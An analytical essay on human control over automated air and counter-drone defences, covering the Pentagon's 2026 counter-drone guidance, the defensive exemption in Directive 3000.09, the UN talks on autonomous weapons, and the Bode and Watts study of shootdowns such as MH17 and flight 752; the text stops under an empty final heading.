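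Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, the correction mostly concerned lawyers. It removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned programmes and a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of its counter-drone task force. Under the new copy, officials are to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction".

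According to the press release, the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, so it does not let any weapon fire with less human approval than before. It affects human control earlier, when the weapon is designed and approved. This stage matters most for a gun that has only a few seconds to fire, so a weaker review could reduce human control even if the rules of engagement did not change.

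Ten days should be enough to judge a well-documented gun that fires only at drones, which are materiel targets. The ban on repeated safety reviews is also reasonable for a weapon with fixed parameters, since a second service would learn little by repeating the first one's review.

A learned classifier is a harder case because developers may want to retrain it whenever a new type of drone appears, and somebody has to decide whether retraining is a "material change". If it never counts as one, a weapon could keep its approval after the part that recognises targets has changed, but reviewers could never keep up if every update required a full review. A workable compromise would be to test each update on a standard set of recorded images, and repeat the full review if the results get worse or the weapon moves to a different kind of place. The task force could add such a rule to the standard testing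 guidelines it adopted in March 2026.

The new incentives mostly favour approval. ExecutiveGov reports that every refusal needs a signed explanation, and neither its summary nor the press release mentions the same requirement for approvals. However, the memorandum also requires commanders to weigh the risk of using a system as well as the risk of delay. It counts a delivery as a success only once operators have the training and permission to use the system lawfully and safely. The slow start of Merops in Kuwait shows that this condition is sensible.

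### How much of the decision to automate

Low cost, which supporters of automation often raise first, is an excellent reason to buy cheap interceptors but has little to do with who approves the shot, because having a person press a button adds almost nothing to the price. A Merops interceptor costs $15,000, so if it hits with probability *p*, destroying a drone costs an average of $15,000 / *p*. C4ISRNET prices a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000, so the defender spends less than the attacker if *p* is above 50% for the cheapest Shahed or 30% for the most expensive. A Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, or 200 times as much as a Merops.

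The number of drones is a better argument for letting turrets fire without human confirmation. Attacks on Ukraine last for hours, and a tired crew will miss things that a camera would not. An exhausted operator may also confirm whatever target the turret selects, a form of automation bias. Requiring a button press would then slow the defence while preserving only the appearance of control.

But remote control can relieve tired crews while keeping a human in the decision. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that its forces have used remotely controlled interceptor drones to hit targets hundreds and even thousands of kilometres from the operator. Rested operators in a quiet region can therefore take over from crews in a city under attack. However, jamming can disrupt the communications this requires, and remote control does not help when a turret has only 4.5 seconds to fire.

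The risk to friendly and civilian aircraft is harder to measure. The Kyiv Independent reported in October that Russia had lost an Mi-8 helicopter to friendly fire over its Voronezh region, but did not say what had hit it. A fighter pilot probably shot down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March. Neither case shows that an automated counter-drone weapon made a mistake. A dozen turrets in closed airspace have had little chance to hit the wrong aircraft, and a clean record in Kyiv would be weak evidence of how the same turret would perform beside a working airport.

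Jamming a drone instead of shooting at it is still dangerous, because it can disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). In November 2026 five federal departments agreed on a joint process for testing and using counter-drone systems in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is necessary. The departments have not published the agreement, so it is unclear what happens if the FAA and the military disagree.

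Ukraine made the setting more structured by restricting its airspace nationwide. The authorities could do the same around an American base during an attack, but hardly around a large airport all year. Where airspace has to stay open, most drones near a base will be slow, many will belong to hobbyists, and an operator will usually have time to look at the picture before anyone fires. Automatic fire is much easier to justify against a jet-powered drone diving at a bridge in Kyiv, provided that F-16 pilots have been told to stay clear.

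## How US policy and the UN talks treat defensive weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on autonomous weapons, exempts most defensive weapons from its strictest review. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting rules without deciding whether those rules will be binding.

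### The exemption in 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Neither version bans any type of autonomous weapon, but both require senior officials to approve such weapons individually. Supervised weapons that defend people against an attack too fast or too large to handle by hand are exempt from this requirement.

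| Condition | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A human supervises the weapon | An operator supervises the weapon |
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel targets |
| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | Time-critical or saturation |
| Defence of bases | Manned installations | Installations with personnel, including defence by a networked weapon somewhere else |
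| Defence of ships and vehicles | Onboard defence of manned platforms | Onboard or networked defence of platforms with people aboard |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Covered once they are deployed, with no condition on the kind of attack |

The change from "not people" to "materiel targets" makes little difference to the weapons now in service, which fire at missiles, shells and drones. But it closes a gap in the 2012 wording, which arguably allowed a weapon to aim at a building with people inside, because a building is not a person. "Materiel" ordinarily means equipment, so the new wording would not cover a building. Neither version clearly excludes a crewed boat or aircraft, so the exemption still allows a weapon to kill people as long as it aims at the vehicle they are in.

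The networking clause matters more. In 2012 the exempt weapon had to be aboard the ship it protected, which fits Phalanx better than an Aegis cruiser guarding a carrier. The 2023 version covers both, as well as a missile battery some distance from the base it protects, firing on data from another unit's radar. This makes military sense because a weapon further out has more time to intercept a missile. But it loosens the limit on area that made the early ship guns easy to accept, and it makes the weapon depend on shared data. Data sharing failed for hours on USS Gettysburg on the night its crew shot down a Navy jet.

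The clause on uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. The original case for the exemption was that people would die if the weapon did not fire and that nobody could approve each shot in time. An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to save, and the 2023 version doesn't require the attack on it to be time-critical. An operator could therefore have ten minutes to look at an approaching vessel and still let the weapon fire automatically. The weapon must fire only at materiel targets and an operator must supervise it, but the policy is looser for uncrewed boats than for crewed ships, even though less is at stake.

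The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting targets that no operator had chosen if the vehicle lost communications. The 2023 exemption omits this rule. The omission may not change much, because a weapon designed to select its own targets when the link fails would no longer count as semi-autonomous, and an operator who has lost the link can't supervise it either. But engineers must now work out from the definitions what the 2012 rule stated directly.

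The updated directive still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its defensive exemption now covers more places and more kinds of vehicle. Garamone (2023) wrote in an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive had not changed, which is true of the general policy but less true of the exemption.

### What the exemption removes

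Exempt weapons do not need senior review. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve other autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, along with the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

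The reviewers must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise judgement, that testing plans are adequate and that lawyers have examined the weapon. Since 2023 they must also verify that the design and the intended way of using it account for risks to "non-targets". At the second review they check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or its data that could cause failures.

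Those last two checks address what went wrong in several of the accidents involving defensive weapons. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a British Tornado coming in to land met them. Yet a new weapon with the same criteria could qualify for the exemption, since it would be defending a base from missiles under an operator's supervision. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended targets and purpose, not on how well it recognises those targets or how many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

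It is reasonable to exempt a gun that fires at missiles over open water from senior review, because three of the most senior people in the Pentagon would add little to the work of the engineers who test it. The case for exemption is much weaker for a system that covers a wide area with friendly aircraft in it. A senior review might still have missed Patriot's loose criteria, which a good testing programme was more likely to find.

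### What still applies to an exempt weapon

The directive's requirements for human judgement, testing, training, legal review and clear displays apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. If engineers change the software after the main operational tests, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. This check gives some protection when developers retrain a drone-recognition program, even though a Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 limits repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons.

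The 2023 version of the directive added two useful requirements. A weapon must now complete its engagements within the geographic area its commander intended, as well as within the intended time, which the 2012 version already required. Acquisition guidance must also require officials to record their decision that a weapon is exempt, ideally before development and again before fielding. People can then ask later who decided that a weapon was defensive and on what grounds, though the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the record.

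Commanders in the field can't extend the exemption on their own. An exempt weapon must go through the senior review before they use or modify it for anything outside the listed purposes, such as firing automatically at people on shore.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version expressly kept the legal review even when the senior review was waived. The 2023 version drops that wording, but a separate paragraph still makes each service responsible for a legal review of any weapon it buys or modifies. The practical effect of the change is therefore probably small.

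Some of the remaining safeguards depend on a Pentagon office that has been understaffed. Weapons that use artificial intelligence must follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a programme of 64 efforts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The audit covered all military AI, not just weapons. The shortage matters little for the original Phalanx, which applies fixed tests to a radar track, but a good deal more for a turret that recognises drones from pictures.

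Both versions of the directive exclude mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. An unsupervised naval mine that cannot tell a warship from a ferry therefore needs no review under the directive, which does cover a gun that a sailor supervises. This exclusion makes the directive a poor guide to how much autonomy the United States permits overall. It regulates weapons that search for and select targets, while other rules cover mines, which are much older and also kill without human approval.

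### Applying the exemption to Phalanx and Trophy

Phalanx has modes that wait for an operator's approval and modes that fire without it. The directive treats a weapon with both as autonomous, even if the crew keeps it in manual most of the time. Phalanx therefore needs the defensive exemption, and it easily qualifies when used against an anti-ship missile because the target is materiel, the ship has people aboard, an operator can stop the gun, and the attack is over in seconds.

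It is more doubtful that the exemption covers automatic fire at a small boat, which is materiel but can leave an operator more than a minute to decide. The 2023 glossary does not define "time-critical". If the term means that the attack would arrive before an operator could decide, the exemption would usually not cover fire at a single boat, though a swarm might count as a saturation attack. If it means only that the crew has to act soon, almost any attack would qualify. The first reading fits the exemption's purpose better.

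Trophy is harder to fit into the exemption. The directive's definition of supervision requires that an operator be able to stop a system before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a tank crew cannot stop a single Trophy shot in time. Under a strict reading, Trophy would therefore fall outside the exemption and go to senior review. A more generous reading would count the damage from one shot as acceptable, so a crew would supervise Trophy well enough if it could switch the system off before it misfired repeatedly. This reading is plausible because the definition clearly tolerates some damage, but the first shot could still kill an infantryman beside the tank.

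### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon appears to have published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public policy.

The memorandum describes only in general terms what the update should contain. It calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that are reliable and controllable and that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The directive's definition of supervision is stricter, because it requires the operator to be able to act before the damage becomes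 unacceptable. A weapon whose crew could correct its settings only after a mistaken shot might count as controllable under the memorandum. If the update used that definition for the defensive exemption, Trophy would qualify more easily, and so would some weapons that can do far more harm with one shot.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked the defence secretary that month how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons against American troops. Gallego (2026) also worried that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after such an incident, which would give an adversary a reason to provoke one by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. The concern about friendly fire is well founded, because most of the known accidents with automated defences have hit the defender's own side or its allies.

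In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official stated that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. In the usual sense of the phrase, that is wrong, because the directive expressly allows weapons whose operators are only on the loop, and exempts many of them from senior review. Taken literally as a rule, the statement would ban Phalanx's automatic mode, and nobody at the Pentagon seems to want such a ban.

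NOTUS also wrote that the directive has no specific testing rules for AI, but the 2023 version has some. For example, testers must confirm that a system's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. Michael Horowitz, who worked on that version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

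A Senate committee has approved a bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks, without explaining what that involves. For defensive weapons, the reporting requirement is probably the most valuable part, because investigators took months or years to explain several of the shootdowns since 2003, and published accounts of some still conflict.

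Outside experts disagree about what an update should fix. A Just Security article calls for sharper definitions. It gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it. A defender who launches interceptors at a wave of attack drones could face the same problem when the wave splits up, although a mistake would matter less if everything in the area were hostile.

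CSIS argues that the software connecting sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system. This proposal is more useful for air defence, because a ship's command system can control several weapons, and a review of the gun alone would miss the part that makes most of the decisions. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, favours building human control into the machine over refining definitions. For a ship's gun, that is good advice if it means fixed limits on what the gun can treat as a target, but bad advice if it means that someone must approve every shot.

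The lack of agreed terms also affects the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The directive doesn't define "fully autonomous". If the phrase means every weapon the directive calls autonomous, a ban would cover supervised missile defences unless the contract exempted them. If it means only weapons that nobody supervises, most missile defences would be unaffected. Neither reading would change the Phalanx gun on a ship, which doesn't need a language model to recognise a missile, but the wording could matter for a model that helped a command centre sort incoming tracks or assign interceptors.

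### The experts' report of September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "elements" of a possible agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, confirm that the law of war applies, and require human judgement and control. They also cover reducing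 risks at each stage from design to use and holding people responsible.

An automatic Phalanx seems to fit that description. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A missile is a target, so a gun that shoots missiles can meet the description without being designed to kill anyone, even though the talks are about "lethal" weapons.

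The July 2026 draft would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A gun that selects targets by fixed speed limits and fires at missiles over the open sea does well on all of these requirements. Using the same gun beside a busy harbour would be harder to justify, and the decisions of a learned drone classifier would be harder to explain.

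By July the draft had already lost an important limit on targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that earlier versions had allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. The July draft also did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty, and it particularly wanted to keep the practical measures on human control.

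More changes followed in the last week of the talks. Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that "important paragraphs" had disappeared, but it named neither the delegations nor the paragraphs. In den Bosch said that the final elements specify how people are to exercise control, but his summary does not mention limits on the area a weapon may cover or how long it may stay switched on. For a defensive weapon, those limits matter more than the general requirement for human control, which nearly every government can already claim to meet.

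### Two more years without a promise of binding rules

Before the treaty's review conference in November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

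The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

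The ICRC has a point, but the new mandate is a little stronger than the old one, under which the experts could only draft elements. The main obstacle is still that a single objection can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties as ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, which is just over half and would be enough to win a vote in most organisations. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution does not oblige the countries that build most of these weapons to accept new limits.

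In September, Russia's delegate had argued that the law of war already covers these weapons and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. He wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. China supported developing new rules under the convention but asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain, which has Phalanxes on its warships, welcomed the report and wanted work to continue under the convention without committing itself to a treaty. Austria warned that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions that the experts had failed to settle in three years.

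### How each position would treat a Phalanx

None of the main participants has asked for a ban on ship guns that shoot down missiles. They disagree about who should set limits on these guns and what else the guns should be allowed to fire at automatically. The last column below is partly inference, since governments rarely discuss individual weapons in the talks.

| Who | Position on new international rules | Likely treatment of Phalanx in automatic mode |
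|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed the plan for a binding treaty | Allowed without senior review against materiel targets in a time-critical or saturation attack |
| Russia | Sees no need for new restrictions | Allowed, with each state choosing its own form of control |
| Israel | Opposed the plan for a binding treaty | Allowed under national rules |
| States seeking a treaty | Want binding prohibitions and restrictions | Probably allowed under conditions on human control and predictable effects |
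| ICRC | Wants a treaty that adds to the existing law | Allowed against missiles and warships, but not against people or objects that are only temporarily military |

The campaigners' position is close to that of the states seeking a treaty. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations, which can ban some weapons and put conditions on others.

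The ICRC's proposal has the most specific consequences for defensive weapons. It would ban any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. It would also ban weapons whose target profile represents people, which would rule out a border gun that fired by itself. The bans do not seem to cover weapons aimed at crewed targets, because the ICRC lists tanks and warships among the objects that an autonomous weapon could attack.

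Its second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. This would rule out attacks on a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers, an example the ICRC gives, but would still allow Phalanx to do its original job.

If militiamen borrow a fishing boat to attack a warship, the boat is a military target during the attack and a civilian boat again the next morning, and radar shows much the same track on both days. The ICRC's rule would still let the crew fire at the boat, but a person would have to select it as the target. The US directive might exempt automatic fire from senior review if the attack counted as time-critical. The ICRC's rule is better here because it keeps a person in the decision and reduces the ship's protection only slightly.

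The rule would be harder to apply to small drones. A Shahed is only a weapon. A shop-bought drone carrying a grenade is much like a Shahed, but one that a soldier is only using to watch a road is closer to the bus. A turret may be unable to distinguish the two in the few seconds before a drone arrives, and a defender who has to wait for an operator could lose people to an armed one. The ICRC's paper does not specify how to treat such drones. Negotiators could allow automatic fire at any drone inside a closed and clearly announced zone, where a mistake would usually destroy a machine rather than kill a person, and require an operator's decision everywhere else.

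## Do air defence systems reduce human control? A 2021 study and the replies

Bode and Watts, who both study international relations, argue that operators of air defence systems often control very little, though nearly every government can claim that people control its weapons. They say that decades of automation have left operators with decisions they lack the time and knowledge to make well, and that governments have accepted this without ever discussing it.

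The study partly contradicts the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, although its authors support the campaign's call for a treaty. In 2020 the campaign had concluded that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because these systems fire at munitions in fairly controlled settings and a person can override them.

### What "meaningful" control means

Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 and deliberately left it loosely defined to give governments something to negotiate over. On a modest reading, it only rules out an operator who presses a button whenever the computer prompts them, without understanding why. On a stricter reading, people must deliberate about the target before every attack, which is impossible with a Phalanx in automatic mode.

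Bode and Watts divide control into three parts, drawing on the work of SIPRI, the ICRC and the campaign:

- The technological part covers limits built into the weapon, such as the types of target it can engage.
- The conditional part covers where, when and for how long people use it.
- Human-machine interaction covers whether the operator understands the weapon, can follow what it is doing and can stop it.

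The earlier work did not rank the three elements of human control. Bode and Watts call human-machine interaction decisive. The dispute centres on this claim because people who defend the use of ship guns rely mostly on the other two elements.

The 2021 study argues that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, it can lack significance because the operator has no real chance to deliberate. It has also lost meaning over the decades because each upgrade has automated another task. A single well-documented engagement can support the first claim, but the second needs evidence of how crews worked in the past and how they work now.

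### The catalogue of 28 systems

For evidence of a decline in human control, Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 systems, which at least 60 countries have operated. It covers 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. Each entry describes the system's upgrades and automated functions. Where they could, they also recorded two indirect measures of automation: how quickly the system can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once. Five of the close-in weapons, including Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds to fire.

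Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate in six seconds, but that is how long the machine takes. The operator's time also depends on how far away the target is and how fast it is moving. If a missile is 37 seconds away and the machine needs 20 seconds, the operator has at most 17. If the machine needs only six, the operator has up to 31. A faster machine can therefore leave a person more time to deliberate, if the crew uses the time saved for checking. The machine's time indicates a loss of control only when the target is so close that the machine needs all the remaining time.

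The catalogue also describes what the systems can do, which may differ from how crews use them. American crews in Iraq, for example, approved each shot from the land-based Phalanx, and the US Army added oversight to Patriot after its batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The authors worked from manufacturers' publicity, official fact sheets, think-tank reports and press coverage, and they acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that a crew may never use an automatic mode.

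Some upgrades even help the operator. The French company Thales added an infrared camera to its Crotale system, and says it lets a person distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, when radar shows only that something is flying. The catalogue is good evidence that machines have taken over more of the work since the 1970s, but much weaker evidence that people now decide less.

### Five shootdowns

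Most of the argument about operators rests on five shootdowns, which Bode and Watts chose partly because far more has been published about the crews involved than about routine operations. The five were the Iran Air flight that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, the two Patriot cases of 2003, Malaysia Airlines flight 17, and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752.

#### Malaysia Airlines flight 17

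On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. International investigators concluded that the launcher had come from Russia and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists.

A Buk battery normally has a vehicle with a large radar, a command vehicle and one or more launchers. This launcher seems to have been working alone in a field. Its crew could probably see that something was flying at 33,000 feet but had no link to civilian air traffic control, which could have told them what it was. Experts quoted in the press thought the crew had mistaken it for a Ukrainian military transport. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the area in the previous four weeks, yet Ukraine had kept the airspace open to airliners.

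It isn't known which mode the crew was using. One expert told reporters that "it's all automatic after the launch starts", but that describes how the missile reaches its target, not who chose the target. If the crew chose it, they most obviously lacked information, which more automation might have supplied, for example by comparing each track with civilian flight data and warning them.

#### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

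On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery fired two missiles at flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander said that the airliner had been flying normally, and that the battery's crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile after several warnings of incoming ones.

This launcher was also cut off from the wider air defence network. According to the commander, the crew tried to get permission to fire but could not get through because of jamming or heavy radio traffic. They reportedly had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw. The commander had reasons to make the mistake sound understandable, so the figure deserves some caution.

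Bode and Watts think the crew was probably using manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that it should not have met the system's criteria for one. If they are right, the system's fixed parameters would have protected the airliner, but a frightened person overrode them.

#### What the five cases have in common

| Aircraft | Deaths | What led to the launch | Time the crew had |
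|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air flight 655, 1988 | 290 | The captain's decision | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Probably the crew's decision | About a minute |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | The system fired after an order to ready the launchers | Not clear |
| Malaysia Airlines flight 17, 2014 | 298 | Probably the crew's decision | Not known |
| Ukraine International flight 752, 2020 | 176 | Probably the crew's decision | Reportedly about ten seconds |

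Only the F/A-18 was clearly lost because a system fired when nobody meant it to. Crews also sometimes had more than a few seconds to think. Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have a few seconds to veto a launch, but they also quote the British finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

Bode and Watts reply that "human error" is too easy a verdict, because it blames junior operators for choices made by designers and commanders. This is their strongest point. Whoever sent a lone Buk launcher to a field beneath an international air route made it likely that the crew would make a mistake, however well they behaved. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. But giving someone a powerful weapon and very little information can make mistakes likely even without much automation. For the two airliners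 lost in 2014 and 2020, that explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that machines eroded human control.

### What a sample of failures can prove

A study of only mistaken shootdowns will find confused operators in nearly all of them, but operators may have been just as confused on days when nothing went wrong. Suppose crews engage 1,000 targets and make ten serious mistakes, and investigators find that operators trusted the machine too much in eight of the ten. The investigators can't tell whether too much trust causes mistakes unless they also know how common it was in the other 990 engagements, which nobody investigated.

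| Crews that trusted too much in the other 990 | Mistakes when crews trusted too much | Mistakes when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 792 | 8 of 800 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| 198 | 8 of 206 (3.9%) | 2 of 794 (0.25%) |

Misplaced trust does not change the chance of a mistake in the top row, but it makes a mistake about 15 times as likely in the bottom row. The ten investigations would read the same in both cases.

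Bode and Watts say that human control has become meaningless "in some situations", and the F/A-18 case is enough to show this. But five cases of failure over 32 years cannot show how common such situations are or whether they are becoming more common.

Investigators also reconstruct failures in great detail. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. Statistics would not have revealed this, so failures are worth studying closely, as long as nobody treats them as a sample of normal operations.

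### The claim about an unspoken norm

Bode and Watts also argue that using these systems has created a norm, which they define as a shared understanding of what is appropriate. On this view, decades of building and using such weapons have led governments to treat a small role for the operator as normal, which could weaken any treaty that requires a larger one.

Governments' descriptions of their own practice give some support for this. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament that systems such as Phalanx still required a human "to authorise weapons release". For automatic mode, that is accurate only if switching the mode on counts as authorisation. The government could have explained how the mode works, and its failure to do so suggests that it was not comfortable with the practice.

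But widespread use does not show that anyone thinks the practice is appropriate. A navy may use automatic mode reluctantly, because it knows no other way to stop a missile in the last few seconds. There would be better evidence of a norm if officials cited air defence to justify giving operators less control over another weapon.

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) extends the argument to two more kinds of technology. One is the loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The models in Bode's research that can attack people can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. A 50 km range covers about 7,900 km², more than a thousand times the area a Phalanx covers. Most makers say a person stays in or on the loop, but many of these weapons seem able to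 attack without one.

Bode's example is the Turkish Kargu-2. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully controls the weapon's missions, though the company had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

The other technology is decision-support software, which sifts data and suggests targets or courses of action. A person still decides, but Bode argues that the software shapes the decision at many earlier points. Bode sees governments accepting a reduced form of human control in all three technologies, mostly without intending to.

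The three cases are similar, but that could be because militaries wanted speed in each of them, not because air defence set a precedent for the others. Loitering munitions also lack several of the limits that made ship guns tolerable, including a small area of operation and a short time in use. Those differences would be enough to defeat the comparison if a government cited Phalanx to defend a weapon that searches for people over thousands of square kilometres.

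Bode's most useful recommendation is that governments specify the human's role. A person might be there to catch errors, act as a fail-safe in an emergency, slow things down, be accountable afterwards or protect human dignity. An officer needs to be able to stop each shot to catch errors, but not to be accountable for the gun.

### Three conditions for operators

Bode and Watts want a treaty to require three things of anyone who supervises such a weapon. The operator must understand how it selects targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the surrounding situation, and must be able to question the machine's choice of target instead of simply trusting it. They take for granted that the operator must also be able to abort an attack.

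These are sensible demands for a long-range system. They would have applied directly to USS Gettysburg in 2024, whose watch did not know the ship's IFF was faulty. The authors also say operators should have sources of information besides the system. A link to civilian air traffic might have saved flight 17, and a working line to headquarters might have saved flight 752.

If the conditions applied to every shot, though, they would rule out some weapons that hardly anyone objects to. Nobody can question the choice of target made by Trophy, a vehicle protection system, in a third of a second. Bode and Watts left such systems out of their catalogue to keep its purpose clear, but recommended that others study them. The omission is unfortunate because these systems would have been the hardest test of the proposal.

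The conditions work better if they apply to the whole period of use. A tank commander who understands Trophy's weaknesses can switch it off before entering a crowd. The conditions would then permit automatic fire for as long as somebody can judge that it is still safe.

### Control in advance

Many critics of the strict view say that control has moved to an earlier stage instead of disappearing. In a 2015 primer, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre counted the design and testing of a weapon and the training of its operators as parts of meaningful control. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof points out that the use of force comes at the end of a long chain of human decisions. Bode and Watts accept that several people contribute at different stages, but deny that this makes up for an operator who cannot judge the target.

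In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a way to make the earlier decisions count. The proposal starts from the advance care directive, a document in which patients set out the treatment they want in case they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander could similarly write an "advance control directive" for a weapon that will act too fast for anyone to follow.

The commander would first have to work with the weapon extensively in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down fast engagements so that people could examine each step and decide whether they approved, and speed up very slow missions, such as months of underwater surveillance, so that people could stay attentive. The directive would then record what the weapon may do and who is accountable for it. Careful reasoning can't be rushed, so the idea is that people should do it when they aren't under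 time pressure.

Devitt offers this as a method and does not specify legal requirements or limits. The medical comparison also has a weakness, because a doctor reading a patient's directive can notice that circumstances have changed in ways the patient did not foresee, while a gun applies its settings regardless. Somebody still has to watch for when those settings stop making sense.

Patriot's record in 2003 suggests that both sides are partly right. Humans could control the system through its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, but nobody seems to have tailored those criteria to Iraq before the war. Control has moved earlier only if a particular person is responsible for the settings, understands them and revises them for each deployment. Otherwise, humans have no more real control through the settings than through an operator who presses a button on command.

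### What happens without automation

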